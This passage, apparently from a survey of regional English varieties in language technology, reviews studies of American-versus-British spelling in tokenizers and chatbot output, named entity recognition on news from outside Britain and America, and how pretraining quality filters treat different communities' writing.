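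StableLM 2 shows that a developer's location is a poor guide to a model's English. Its developer, Stability AI, is British, but its tokenizer splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does. The two tokenizers also share 100,256 tokens with the same ID numbers, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A company that reuses another company's tokenizer can inherit any preference for American words without choosing American English.

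#### Whether longer words explain the gap

British spellings are often longer. "Colour" has one more letter than "color", and "jewellery" has two more than "jewelry". A longer word tends to need more tokens even if both forms are equally common, and fertility is not adjusted for length. Some of the spelling gap could therefore come from word length rather than the training text.

Length seems less likely to explain the vocabulary gap, because "lift" and "flat" are shorter than "elevator" and "apartment". But Nayeem and Rafiei sorted pairs with a mechanical rule that places leftover pairs of unequal length under vocabulary. Taken literally, the rule would put "program" and "programme" there, although their table of examples lists that pair under spelling. If the vocabulary group contains such pairs, length may explain part of that gap too. Comparing only pairs of equal length, such as "organize"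 and "organise", would help settle the question.

#### Whether the gap matters

Companies often charge by the token, so British users could in principle pay a tiny amount more. If one word in 100 in a British text is a listed spelling, and each uses an extra 0.12 tokens, as with GPT-4o, a 10,000-word report would need 12 extra tokens out of well over 10,000.

The effect on accuracy also seems small. Wegmann and colleagues trained a series of small BERT models, changing one tokenizer setting at a time. One setting was the sample of text used to build the tokenizer, for which they compared about 1.5 billion words each of Wikipedia articles, tweets and medical abstracts. They tested the models on tasks where the variety of English should make no difference, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and on tasks where a spelling like "learnt" is a useful clue, such as deciding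 whether two texts have the same author.

The choice of text made less difference than any other setting. On the first kind of task, the average scores were 76.1 for Wikipedia, 76.2 for tweets and 76.1 for medical abstracts. On the second kind, they were 62.8, 63.4 and 63.0. The pre-tokenizer, a rule that cuts text into word-like chunks before any joining begins, made the most difference, with averages from 68.3 to 76.6 on the first kind of task. Most of that range came from models with no pre-tokenizer, but without those models the range was still 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the choice of text.

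This is only indirect evidence about British English. Wegmann and colleagues did not compare American and British samples, and they created their non-standard test sentences with Multi-VALUE, the rewriting program that Pan and colleagues used on BoolQ. But a tokenizer built from medical abstracts must split many everyday words awkwardly, and the models using it still performed adequately. A 4.5% difference in tokens for a small group of words is unlikely to reduce performance more.

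### The probability of "colour"

Tokenizers only determine how a word is cut up. To find out how likely models consider each spelling, Nayeem and Rafiei put the words into short sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", and measured the loss,

loss = −(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence. The loss is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually appear. For the strictest comparison they kept only pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens, so a difference in token count could not affect the result.

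In a test of five families of small open models, each in a base version and a version with further training, all ten models had a higher loss on the British sentences. The gap ranged from 0.189 per token for the base version of Llama 3.1 to 0.420 for the further-trained version of Falcon3.

In a sentence of six tokens, Llama's gap of 0.189 per token adds up to 1.13, which makes the American version *e*^1.13, or about 3.1, times as probable as the British one. In a corpus with 75% American spelling, the American form is three times as common, so Llama's gap is about what one would expect if the model simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text. Falcon3's gap of 0.420 makes the American version of a six-token sentence about 12 times as probable, far more than the corpora would suggest.

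The further-trained version had the larger gap in all five families. That fits the American majority in post-training data, but further training also changes how a model handles a sentence outside a conversation. Nayeem and Rafiei say that establishing the cause would require a controlled experiment.

All ten models had a higher loss on the British version than on the American version in every pair. The corpora were less uniform, and their "-og" and "-ogue" spellings were fairly balanced because Americans also often write "dialogue" and "catalogue". The strict comparison used only pairs that Nayeem and Rafiei rated as "core-quality", which may have removed such exceptions.

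The sentences also contain no hint of where the writer is from, so guessing the more common spelling is reasonable. A letter containing "favourite" and "travelling" would probably raise the probability of "colour", but the strict comparison included no such texts.

### What chatbots write

For the last stage, Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models 300 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from ELI5, a collection of questions and informal explanations from Reddit. They first removed any question containing a word from their list, so that the question's spelling could not influence the answer. Each model answered every question twice in about 50 words, once when asked for "English" and once when asked for "British English (en-GB)". DIALIGN then classified the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers it classified as American for seven of the models.

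| Model | Natural Questions: English, British English | ELI5: English, British English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.00, 45.33 | 77.00, 34.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.00, 51.00 | 75.33, 42.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.67, 42.33 | 73.33, 37.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.67, 47.33 | 69.00, 30.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.67, 41.67 | 73.33, 40.47 |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.67, 66.00 | 66.00, 63.33 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.00, 69.67 | 73.33, 67.00 |

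Asking the larger models for British English clearly helped, but many of their answers still counted as American. Answers from the British-developed StableLM 2 barely changed. It is a very small model and averaged 83 words on Natural Questions when asked for 50, so it may just be bad at following instructions.

DIALIGN labels every answer as American or British, even if it contains no distinctive spelling, and small differences in phrase frequency then determine the label. GPT-4o's figure of 45.33% therefore does not mean that nearly half its answers contained spellings like "color". The topic also affects the label. Many Natural Questions are about American subjects, and an answer about a baseball season will contain phrases common in American books, even if a British person wrote it.

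The change between the two requests is better evidence than either percentage, because the questions were the same both times. GPT-4o's figure fell by about 34 points, so the model can move towards British English, but it writes something more American without a request. To judge whether 45.33% is a failure, researchers would need DIALIGN scores for British people's answers to the same questions. If those answers scored 40% American, 45.33% would be a good result for GPT-4o.

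All ten models came out between January 2024 and March 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with much stronger models. Newer models may follow a request for British English more reliably. The loss comparison includes one later family, Ministral 3 from December 2025, which showed the same American advantage. Its gap grew the least with further training, from 0.213 to 0.234.

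### What share would be fair

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether each corpus differed from an even split between American and British forms. An even split is a convenient statistical baseline, but it isn't obviously the right target.

Whether Wikipedia's 72.94% American share is low or high relative to population depends on which countries are counted. The United States has about 340 million people and the United Kingdom about 69 million, so Americans make up 83% of the two countries' total, which is more than Wikipedia's share. But British spelling is also standard in India, Nigeria and many other countries. If India has as many English speakers as the United States, and all of them use British spelling, the American share of the population falls to about 45%, before counting Nigeria.

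A third possibility is to match the spelling of the system's users. Developers of a chatbot for schools in Lagos have little reason to reproduce the spelling of the whole web. This standard seems the most sensible for a finished product, but it can't give a single target for a corpus that many developers share.

A fair share of British text also matters less if a model has enough examples to learn both spellings. C4 contains 156 billion tokens, so even a British minority is a lot of text. The models in these tests had seen plenty of examples of "colour", but they had learned that "color" was more common and used it unless someone asked for British spelling.

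### Whether users are worse off

Models seem to understand British spelling well. Nayeem and Rafiei compared models' internal representations of matched sentences, using a similarity score where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. In the final layer, American and British versions of a sentence averaged 0.989, while American sentences and copies with altered letters averaged 0.928. British spelling therefore changed the representations much less than typos did.

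Chari and colleagues tested seven search systems on MS MARCO, using 173 queries with British spellings and 1,672 with American ones. One system, BM25, matches words directly. The other six used neural networks, two of them to re-rank BM25's results. The researchers scored each query by the position of the first relevant result, from 1 for first place and 1/2 for second down to 1/10 for tenth, then averaged the scores for each system.

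They converted the queries and documents to British spelling, then to American spelling. If training on mostly American text had made the systems worse at British English, the American version should have scored higher. Most systems showed no significant difference. On the originally British queries, the neural system SPLADE scored 0.366 with everything in British spelling and 0.358 in American spelling.

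Retrieval got worse when the queries followed one spelling convention and all the documents followed the other. On the same set of queries, BM25's score fell from 0.162 with unaltered text to 0.067, and SPLADE's fell from 0.373 to 0.309. BM25's score fell because it fails to match words that are spelled differently. It does not learn from training text, so an American bias in a dataset can't have caused the drop.

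These falls probably exaggerate what users experience. A normal collection contains both spellings, and the unaltered documents worked well for British queries. The automatic conversion also introduced odd wording, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. In one example from Chari and colleagues, it changed "gases" to "gasses" to make a query about Mars American, although "gases" is also the usual American spelling. The risk is more realistic on a small website that uses one spelling throughout, such as an American hospital's site where a British parent searches for "paediatric".

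The clearest remaining problem is the spelling in the text that models write. A teacher in Lagos who asks for a worksheet may have to change "color" to "colour" before giving it to a class, and a pupil who copies a chatbot's spelling may lose marks. Neither study measured how often this happens or how much people mind. Chari and colleagues suggest asking users whether they prefer search systems that favour their own spelling, and the same question is worth asking about chatbots.

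## Name recognition trained on American and British news

Named entity recognition is the task of finding names in a text and labelling each one as a person, place, organisation or something else. Privacy filters, for example, use it to find names to remove. A word list can convert "colour" to "color", but no list covers every politician, village and company in the news. *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER* (2026) describes the task as largely solved for English by the early 2020s. But the most popular test, according to Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), is the English part of CoNLL 2003, whose articles all come from the British news agency Reuters.

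### CoNLL 2003 and OntoNotes

*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, describes 946 training articles from late August 1996 and 231 test articles from that December. People at the University of Antwerp in Belgium labelled the names by hand as persons, locations, organisations or "miscellaneous", which includes events and adjectives such as "Italian". The source text is British, but the annotators probably were not, though the paper does not give their first languages.

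OntoNotes is more American. *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, 2013) contains about 1.4 million English words from news, broadcasts, websites and telephone calls. It has 18 labels, some for dates and numbers. BBN Technologies and three American universities built the dataset, but its catalogue entry does not describe the annotators.

Both sets of labels are still in use. ÚFAL's *NameTag 3 Models* describes a name recogniser, updated in May 2026, that uses the CoNLL labels by default and offers the OntoNotes labels as an option.

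### How F1 counts a name

Researchers usually score these systems with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the names a program marked that are correct, and recall is the share of the names in the text that it found. Then

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The sentence "President Yoon Suk-yeol met Anne Smith in Nairobi" contains three names. If a program marks "Anne Smith" and "Nairobi" correctly but marks "Yoon" and "yeol" as two separate people, two of its four marked names are correct, so precision is 50%. It found two of the three real names, so recall is 67%, and F1 is 57%. Unlike the F1 score for SQuAD, this one gives no credit for part of a name.

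### News from outside Britain and America

*Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers work well on Global Englishes?* (Shan, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) presents the Worldwide English NER Dataset, a collection of 1,075 English news articles from publishers outside Britain and the United States. Of these, 346 came from Asia, 246 from Africa, 232 from Latin America, 164 from the Middle East and 87 from Indigenous news in Canada and Oceania.

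MLTwist, a contractor, hired Aya Data, a company in Ghana, to label the names. One annotator labelled each batch, then a member of the research team and someone from MLTwist agreed on the final labels. The annotators' labels matched the final ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The annotators were fluent in English, but most of the articles were as foreign to them as they would be to an American.

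Shan and colleagues tested four widely used toolkits: CoreNLP, Stanza, Flair and spaCy. Some versions represented each word with a fixed list of numbers, called a word vector. Others used transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, which represent a word differently depending on the words around it. RoBERTa and ELECTRA are transformers of the same generation as BERT. The table shows F1 scores for some of the systems.

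| System | Trained on | Test set from the same dataset | Worldwide test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreNLP | CoNLL | 89.27 | 70.47 |
| Stanza, word vectors | CoNLL | 91.02 | 77.35 |
| Stanza, RoBERTa | CoNLL | 92.54 | 83.29 |
| Flair, large | CoNLL | 91.71 | 85.81 |
| Stanza, RoBERTa | OntoNotes | 91.43 | 76.92 |
| spaCy, small | OntoNotes | 84.51 | 57.22 |
| spaCy, transformer | OntoNotes | 91.72 | 76.25 |

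All seven systems did worse on the Worldwide articles, and five lost more than 10 points. CoreNLP's score fell furthest for organisations, from 85.63 to 58.75.

The paper's abstract gives Oceania and Africa the largest drops and calls Asia and the Middle East comparatively strong. Its detailed scores only partly agree. These are for Stanza with RoBERTa:

| Region | Trained on CoNLL | Trained on Worldwide | Difference |
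|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 85.19 | 92.18 | 6.99 |
| Latin America | 83.24 | 90.16 | 6.92 |
| Africa | 83.11 | 89.59 | 6.48 |
| Middle East | 82.75 | 88.79 | 6.04 |
| Indigenous Canada and Oceania | 76.12 | 86.83 | 10.71 |

Scores were highest for Asia and lowest for the Indigenous articles, with Africa close to average and the Middle East second lowest. The last column is a better guide to what CoNLL lacks, because some articles are hard for any model. By that measure, Africa and the Middle East are similar to Asia, and only the Indigenous articles stand out. The test set has only about 17 of them.

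### Names the systems got wrong

In the study, the model trained on CoNLL misread the name of Yoon Suk-yeol, then president of South Korea, marking the first and last parts as separate people and skipping the middle. Most of the errors with personal names were in Asian articles. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the structure of names like "Chen Mei-hsiu", since names in CoNLL usually have just a first and a last part.

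Models mislabelled institutions even when the sentence explained what they were. One model labelled TRT Haber, a Turkish news channel, as a person, although the words "state-owned broadcaster" came just before it. CoreNLP recognised "Nuluujaat Land Guardians", the name of an Inuit group, as a name but labelled it "miscellaneous". In a list of Ghanaian film credits, a model labelled titles such as *Ghana Jollof* and *Accra Medic* as organisations.

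In a sentence that mentioned the Australian prime minister's "attendance at Garma", an Indigenous festival, the model labelled Garma as a place. When the researchers replaced "Garma" with "Thanksgiving", the model labelled it correctly. Only the name had changed, so the unfamiliar name must have caused the error.

Abbreviations of local organisations can be even harder to recognise because many have other meanings. In *How well ChatGPT understand Malaysian English?*, Chanthran, Soon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to find the names in 195 Malaysian news articles. It missed "ATM", which in Malaysia can mean the armed forces (Angkatan Tentera Malaysia) as well as a cash machine, and "PN", the political coalition Perikatan Nasional. The party abbreviation "EFF" poses a similar problem in South African posts.

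ChatGPT's best F1 score was 0.497, while the human annotators agreed with each other at about 0.81. ChatGPT missed every abbreviated organisation and skipped shortened names such as "Noor Hisham Abdullah" when the full name with titles had already appeared, so it may have been ignoring second mentions, whichever country they came from. The researchers ran the test on ChatGPT's website between April and August 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

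### How much of the drop comes from the English

Shan and colleagues attribute most of the drop to regional differences, which could mean unfamiliar names or an unfamiliar variety of English. The datasets also differ in date, subject and labelling rules.

Unfamiliar names can lower a model's accuracy. In *Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020), Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues replaced every person's name in the CoNLL test articles with a typical name from one country and left the other words unchanged. BERT's F1 score for people was 98.2 on the original articles. It rose to 99.1 with common American names and 98.6 with Indian ones, but fell to 93.8 with Nigerian names and 89.8 with Vietnamese ones. With a deliberately difficult set of American names, including Native American and African American names and ones like "Madison" and "Brown", it was 92.3, lower than with Nigerian names. These scores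 give credit for parts of names, so they are not directly comparable with the drops in Shan and colleagues' study.

Agarwal and colleagues then replaced the names of places and organisations as well. With Indian names throughout, BERT's overall score fell from 94.4 to 91.5. Indian personal names had caused no loss, so the place and organisation names probably caused the drop.

The age of the training data matters less, at least for the better models. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, labelled Reuters articles from December 2020 in the CoNLL style. RoBERTa-large, trained on the 1996 articles, did slightly better on the new ones. But Flair's score fell by 5.6%, and one older word-vector model's score fell by 20%. The age of the data could therefore explain a good part of the drop for the older systems in Shan and colleagues' tests.

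#### Differences in labelling rules

Some of the apparent errors come from differences in annotation guidelines. CoNLL labels "US$" as a miscellaneous name but leaves the yen and the zloty unlabelled, while the Worldwide dataset labels all currencies. A model trained on CoNLL therefore lost points for skipping the rupee and the baht, and Shan and colleagues found hundreds of such cases. Currencies make up about 3% of the names in the Worldwide test set, so missing all of them would lower the score by less than two points.

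OntoNotes often includes "the" in a name, as in "the White House", and the Worldwide dataset rarely does. Because F1 requires an exact match, a difference of that one word makes the whole name count as wrong. This may help explain why scores dropped further for models trained on OntoNotes than for those trained on CoNLL. Such differences are common. In *OpenNER 1.0*, Palen-Michel, Pickering and colleagues (2024) gave 36 name datasets matching labels, but they warn that the datasets' annotation rules still differ. Some datasets label a company's premises as a location and others as an organisation.

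The drop is larger in the opposite direction. Stanza with RoBERTa, trained only on the Worldwide articles, scored 90.23 on their test set and 75.69 on CoNLL's. It still recognised people well (94.88) but did badly on organisations (63.07). CoNLL contains many sports results, where "Cagliari" is a football club and is therefore labelled as an organisation. A model trained on other news would probably take it for the Italian city. Some of the drop in both directions may therefore come from differences in subject matter.

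#### A test with Asian articles

Shan and colleagues also varied the training data and tested each version on the Asian articles.

| Training data | Tokens | F1 on Asian articles |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 203,621 | 85.19 |
| CoNLL and the four other regions | 521,580 | 88.51 |
| CoNLL and Asia | 351,792 | 90.36 |
| CoNLL and all five regions | 669,751 | 92.30 |

They conclude that articles from the right region help more than a larger number from elsewhere, and the middle rows support this. But articles from the four other regions, with none from Asia, still produced 3.3 of the 7.1 points gained in total. Part of that gain may come from names that appear in the news everywhere. The articles also followed the same labelling rules as the Asian test set and were more recent than CoNLL's. A fair share of the original drop therefore probably had little to do with Asia.

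#### The language around the names

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the variety of English. Researchers could do this by reversing Agarwal and colleagues' method, keeping the names and rewriting the sentences around them in, say, Indian English.

The Worldwide dataset would be poorly suited to detecting this effect. The country list in Stanford NLP's *en-worldwide-newswire* has 104 articles from China, 71 from India, 23 from Kenya and 20 from Ghana, and no separate entry for Nigeria or Singapore. Many articles come from countries where English is a foreign language. Professional news writing also tends to stay close to a national standard.

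Malaysian English offers somewhat better evidence because words from the variety become part of the names. "Datuk Seri" and "Tan Sri" are honorifics, and "Bukit Bintang City Centre" mixes Malay and English. In *Malaysian English News Decoded* (2024), Chanthran, Soon and colleagues tested spaCy, Flair, Stanza and the Malaysian toolkit Malaya on news sentences and got F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.58. They used only 30 sentences, with no matching American or British ones. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a later study by the same group, gave language models extra pretraining on Malaysian English. The overall score did not improve significantly, although scores for individual labels did.

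### Training on both kinds of news

If the missing names are the problem, developers can add articles that contain them, but this might make a model worse at American and British news. Shan and colleagues tested this by training on a standard dataset and the Worldwide dataset together. Each cell below gives the score of a model trained only on data matching the test, followed by the combined model's score.

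| System and standard dataset | Standard test set | Worldwide test set |
|---|---|---|
| CoreNLP, CoNLL | 89.27, 88.86 | 82.65, 83.04 |
| Stanza with RoBERTa, CoNLL | 92.54, 91.99 | 90.23, 90.10 |
| Stanza with ELECTRA, CoNLL | 93.18, 92.82 | 90.11, 89.99 |
| Stanza with RoBERTa, OntoNotes | 91.43, 90.80 | 89.31, 86.86 |
| Stanza with ELECTRA, OntoNotes | 92.55, 91.62 | 88.97, 87.79 |

Shan and colleagues report a loss of 1 to 2 points on both test sets, though most of the losses in the table are smaller than that and the largest is about 2.5. Developers would sacrifice accuracy for coverage if they replaced the old data with the new, since the model trained only on Worldwide articles lost about 17 points on CoNLL. The trade-off almost disappears if they train on both.

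The gain on the Worldwide test set is probably larger than a newspaper in Lagos would get. Shan and colleagues split their articles at random within each region, so the training and test articles shared labelling rules and often publishers. They acknowledge that no dataset will contain every name a model might have to recognize.

The toolkit's developers have since released a version of this remedy with Stanza 1.6.0. The new model is trained on both OntoNotes and the Worldwide articles and keeps the 18 OntoNotes labels. According to the release notes, in one configuration its score fell from 88.71 to 88.24 on OntoNotes and rose from 69.29 to 75.75 on the Worldwide test set. The gain is much larger than the loss, but well below the gains in the paper. The model was trained on the two sets of labels separately, so it may have learned to recognize the new names without adopting the Worldwide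 dataset's rules.

### Place names and newer language models

Large language models may need less of this extra training. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several of them found place names in 467 English reports about humanitarian crises. The table shows the percentage of names that three systems missed, counting a partly marked name as found.

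| System | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, medium, without a transformer | 25 | 28 | 11 | 6 |
| spaCy, transformer | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5 almost eliminated the regional gap with only a few examples in its instructions and no special training. However, it also marked more things that were not place names, and a spaCy model trained on these reports had a slightly higher F1 score, 0.94 compared with 0.92. Fewer than 2% of the places were in Europe, so the Europe column is the least reliable.

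These results fit the view that unfamiliar names caused much of the earlier trouble, since pretraining on far more text exposes a model to far more of them. But international agencies distribute most such reports, so their English may vary less than their place names do. The test also left out the names of people and organisations. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that language models could still miss people's names when they were ambiguous. Organisations would be the harder test, because CoreNLP's largest losses were on them and their abbreviations often mean something else elsewhere.

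## Web filters that treat Wikipedia as the model of good writing

A language model can learn an unfamiliar name or phrase during pretraining only if the corpus includes a page containing it. Most developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of spam, menus and stray code. The archive is too large for anyone to read, so they use programs called quality filters to score each page and select which to keep. For years the usual filters gave high scores to pages that resembled Wikipedia, books or popular news articles. Such filters could also discard good writing by people who use English differently. Researchers have found that the scores depend heavily on topic and somewhat on wealth and place. The effect of the variety of English is much harder to determine.

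### How developers train a quality filter

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method:

1. Collect a reference set of text that the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, and a sample of raw web pages of about the same size.
2. Turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its words.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
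4. Use it to give every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means that the page looks like reference text. Keep the highest-scoring pages.

The developers label pages by source without judging each one, so a well-written Kenyan blog in the raw sample would count as an example of bad text.

With samples of equal size, an ideal classifier would give a page the score

*s* = *p*(reference) / (*p*(reference) + *p*(web)),

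where each *p* is the probability of finding such a page in that set. Suppose a phrase appears once per million words in the reference set and four times per million on the web. On that evidence alone, the score is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the phrase appears once per million words in both, the score is 0.5. A Kenyan expression therefore doesn't lower a page's score just by being rare. It has to be rarer in the reference set than on the web, which is probably true of most informal local expressions when the reference set is an encyclopedia.

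### GPT-3's sampling rule

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is the best-known example. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText as positive examples, and unfiltered Common Crawl as negative examples. WebText contains pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes.

Instead of a fixed cut-off, they drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − *s*. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are large, with its parameter α set to 9. In the version they used, a draw exceeds *x* with probability (1 + *x*)^−α, so a page with score *s* survives with probability

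(2 − *s*)^−9.

A page that scores 0.9 has a 1/1.1⁹, or about 42%, chance of being kept, and one that scores 0.5 has a 1/1.5⁹, or about 2.6%, chance. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used the same rule with α = 3, which is much more lenient.

| Score | Survival with α = 9 | Survival with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

The Pile's builders chose α = 3 because it kept 23.9% of the pages, which gave them the amount of text they needed. Setting α = 9 would have kept 6.0%.

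As OpenAI intended, the random draw keeps some pages that look nothing like the reference text. But a small drop in score sharply reduces a page's chance of being kept, from 42% at a score of 0.90 to 28% at 0.85. A community whose pages score only slightly lower on average can therefore lose many more of them.

### American school newspapers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, were the first to test closely whose writing this filter kept. They first examined the reference text, using an open copy of WebText. Its most common sources were the BBC and the Guardian, with 1.5% of documents each, followed by the Washington Post and the New York Times. All ten of the most common sites were American, British or Canadian, or belonged to an international news agency. British spelling is therefore unlikely to have hurt a page's chances much, but Indian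 and Nigerian journalism had no comparable place in the reference text.

OpenAI had not released its filter, so Gururangan and colleagues trained a replica, which distinguished reference text from raw web text with 91.7% accuracy. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and matched the schools to census data for their areas. The table shows how the average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed with each factor when the others stayed the same.

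| Difference between two schools | Change in score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with degrees | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. For example, one public school might be in a rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $125,000, and another of the same size in a city where 60% have degrees and a typical home costs $500,000. The figures in the table predict a gap of about 11 points between their articles' scores. If the city school's article scores 0.50 and the rural school's 0.39, GPT-3's rule keeps 2.6% of articles with the city school's score and 1.4% of those with the rural school's, so the rural school loses almost half of what it would have contributed with the higher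 score.

That example compares two extremes, and the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Scores also rose by 9 points with each doubling in length, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The main comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, length or pronouns, so rural newspapers may have scored lower because they ran shorter pieces or more school announcements, which scored especially low. Gururangan and colleagues did not measure dialect, so although the filter favoured some places, their results do not show that it penalised the English written in others.

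#### Other ideas of quality

They also compared the filter's scores with three human judgements of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got similar scores. For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the correlation with the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question, with answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scoring about 70 points higher than answers about whether to travel in a group. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and even amateur fan fiction.

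GPT-3's rule changes the odds of keeping a page at every score, so it favours some coherent pages over others. A defender could reply that the filter was built to remove junk such as menus, and could do that well even if it were useless at marking essays. Nearly everything in these comparisons is coherent writing, so they don't test this. But that would be a better defence of a filter that only removed pages below a low cut-off.

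### Websites by occupation and region

The school newspapers all came from one country. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people or organisations describe themselves, and used programs to extract topics, occupations and countries from those pages. It then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Four were classifiers with different reference sets, one measured how predictable a page was to a model trained on Wikipedia, one applied fixed rules for features such as length and repetition, and four detected English.

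If each classifier removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, the replica of GPT-3's filter would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' ("realtors"). The classifier that used pages cited by Wikipedia as its reference set would remove 25% of quilters' pages. Correspondents and historians scored well with both. More prestigious occupations tended to score higher with all five filters that used a trained model to judge quality, but the correlations were 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige explained about 3% to 5% of the differences between occupations.

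Their tables suggest that a page's topic mattered more than its variety of English. With Wikipedia alone as the reference set, the filter would remove 19% of pages by people who called themselves "mommy", the American form, and 18% of pages by those who used the British "mummy". It seems to have penalised writing about family life about equally in both countries.

#### Regions after adjusting for topic

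Lucy and colleagues then estimated how a site's region affects its score, holding topic, length and type of creator constant. They used one variable for the continent and another for the five "core" English-speaking countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The figures below are the sum of the two effects, in standard deviations of the score, with African sites as the baseline.

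| Reference set | United States | Britain | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and linked pages (as for GPT-3) | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |

American and British sites score slightly lower in two of the three rows, and every difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They should score much higher if these filters penalised Indian or Nigerian English heavily. For comparison, sites about news and sites about cleaning services were almost a full standard deviation apart with the GPT-3 replica.

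The continents are crude categories because "Asia" combines India, where many people use English every day, with China, where far fewer do. Holding the topic constant also leaves out regional differences that arise from topic. Eastern Asian sites often described factory equipment, which most filters scored poorly, and those pages disappear from a corpus whether the cause is topic or region.

The language detectors disadvantaged Asian pages more clearly, even after the same adjustments. One of them, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language. In others, the detectors misclassified English passages containing local names as another language. The study probably understates the loss, because it first excluded every page that another detector rated unlikely to be English. For a writer in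 Mumbai, the check for English may be a bigger obstacle than the check for resemblance to Wikipedia.

Filters trained on Wikipedia can still score the same topics differently. Lucy and colleagues used it to train both a classifier and the model that measured predictability, and the two filters' average scores for 50 topics correlated at only 0.38.

### African American English in open corpora

Country labels can't show how filters treat varieties of English within the United States. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pretraining corpora for African American English, which they call African American Language. They used a classifier that other researchers had trained on tweets. The table shows the share of documents in seven corpora that the classifier labelled as African American English.

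| Corpus | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 has the highest share of African American English and applies little filtering. FineWeb-Edu has the lowest, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, and keeps only pages that a filter scores as educational. The original RedPajama used a filter trained on pages cited by Wikipedia. This pattern is consistent with strict filters removing African American English, although the corpora also draw on different sources.

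Deas and colleagues say African American Language is underrepresented compared with the population of the United States. They are surely right, but that population is a poor benchmark for web text, because many Black Americans write in a more standard English than they speak, and many English web pages are written by people in other countries.

#### What native speakers found

Three native speakers with training in linguistics or computing checked 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of African American English in 45% of the texts that the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it had given at least 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The shares in the table are therefore rough and may well be too high.

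The classifier also confused language varieties, because it was trained on American tweets and had no good way to tell them apart. The native speakers noticed a passage in Hawaiian Creole, and one published example, which includes "You go dey hear" and "Catch am", looks like Nigerian Pidgin.

The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these texts did not appear to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the variety in advertisements. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 may therefore learn African American English largely from songs, marketing and machine-made text.

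The annotators also rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a language model to produce. These figures are much weaker evidence because agreement between the annotators was slight on appropriateness and no better than chance on stereotypes. Different annotators could have produced quite different results.

#### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on 235,490 documents labelled as African American English and an equal number labelled as White Mainstream English, their term for the standard American variety. Thirteen filters gave the African American English documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as the reference set, though one would expect such filters to favour White Mainstream English if resemblance to Wikipedia were the main problem. Other filters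 that used Wikipedia together with books or linked pages favoured the White Mainstream English documents.

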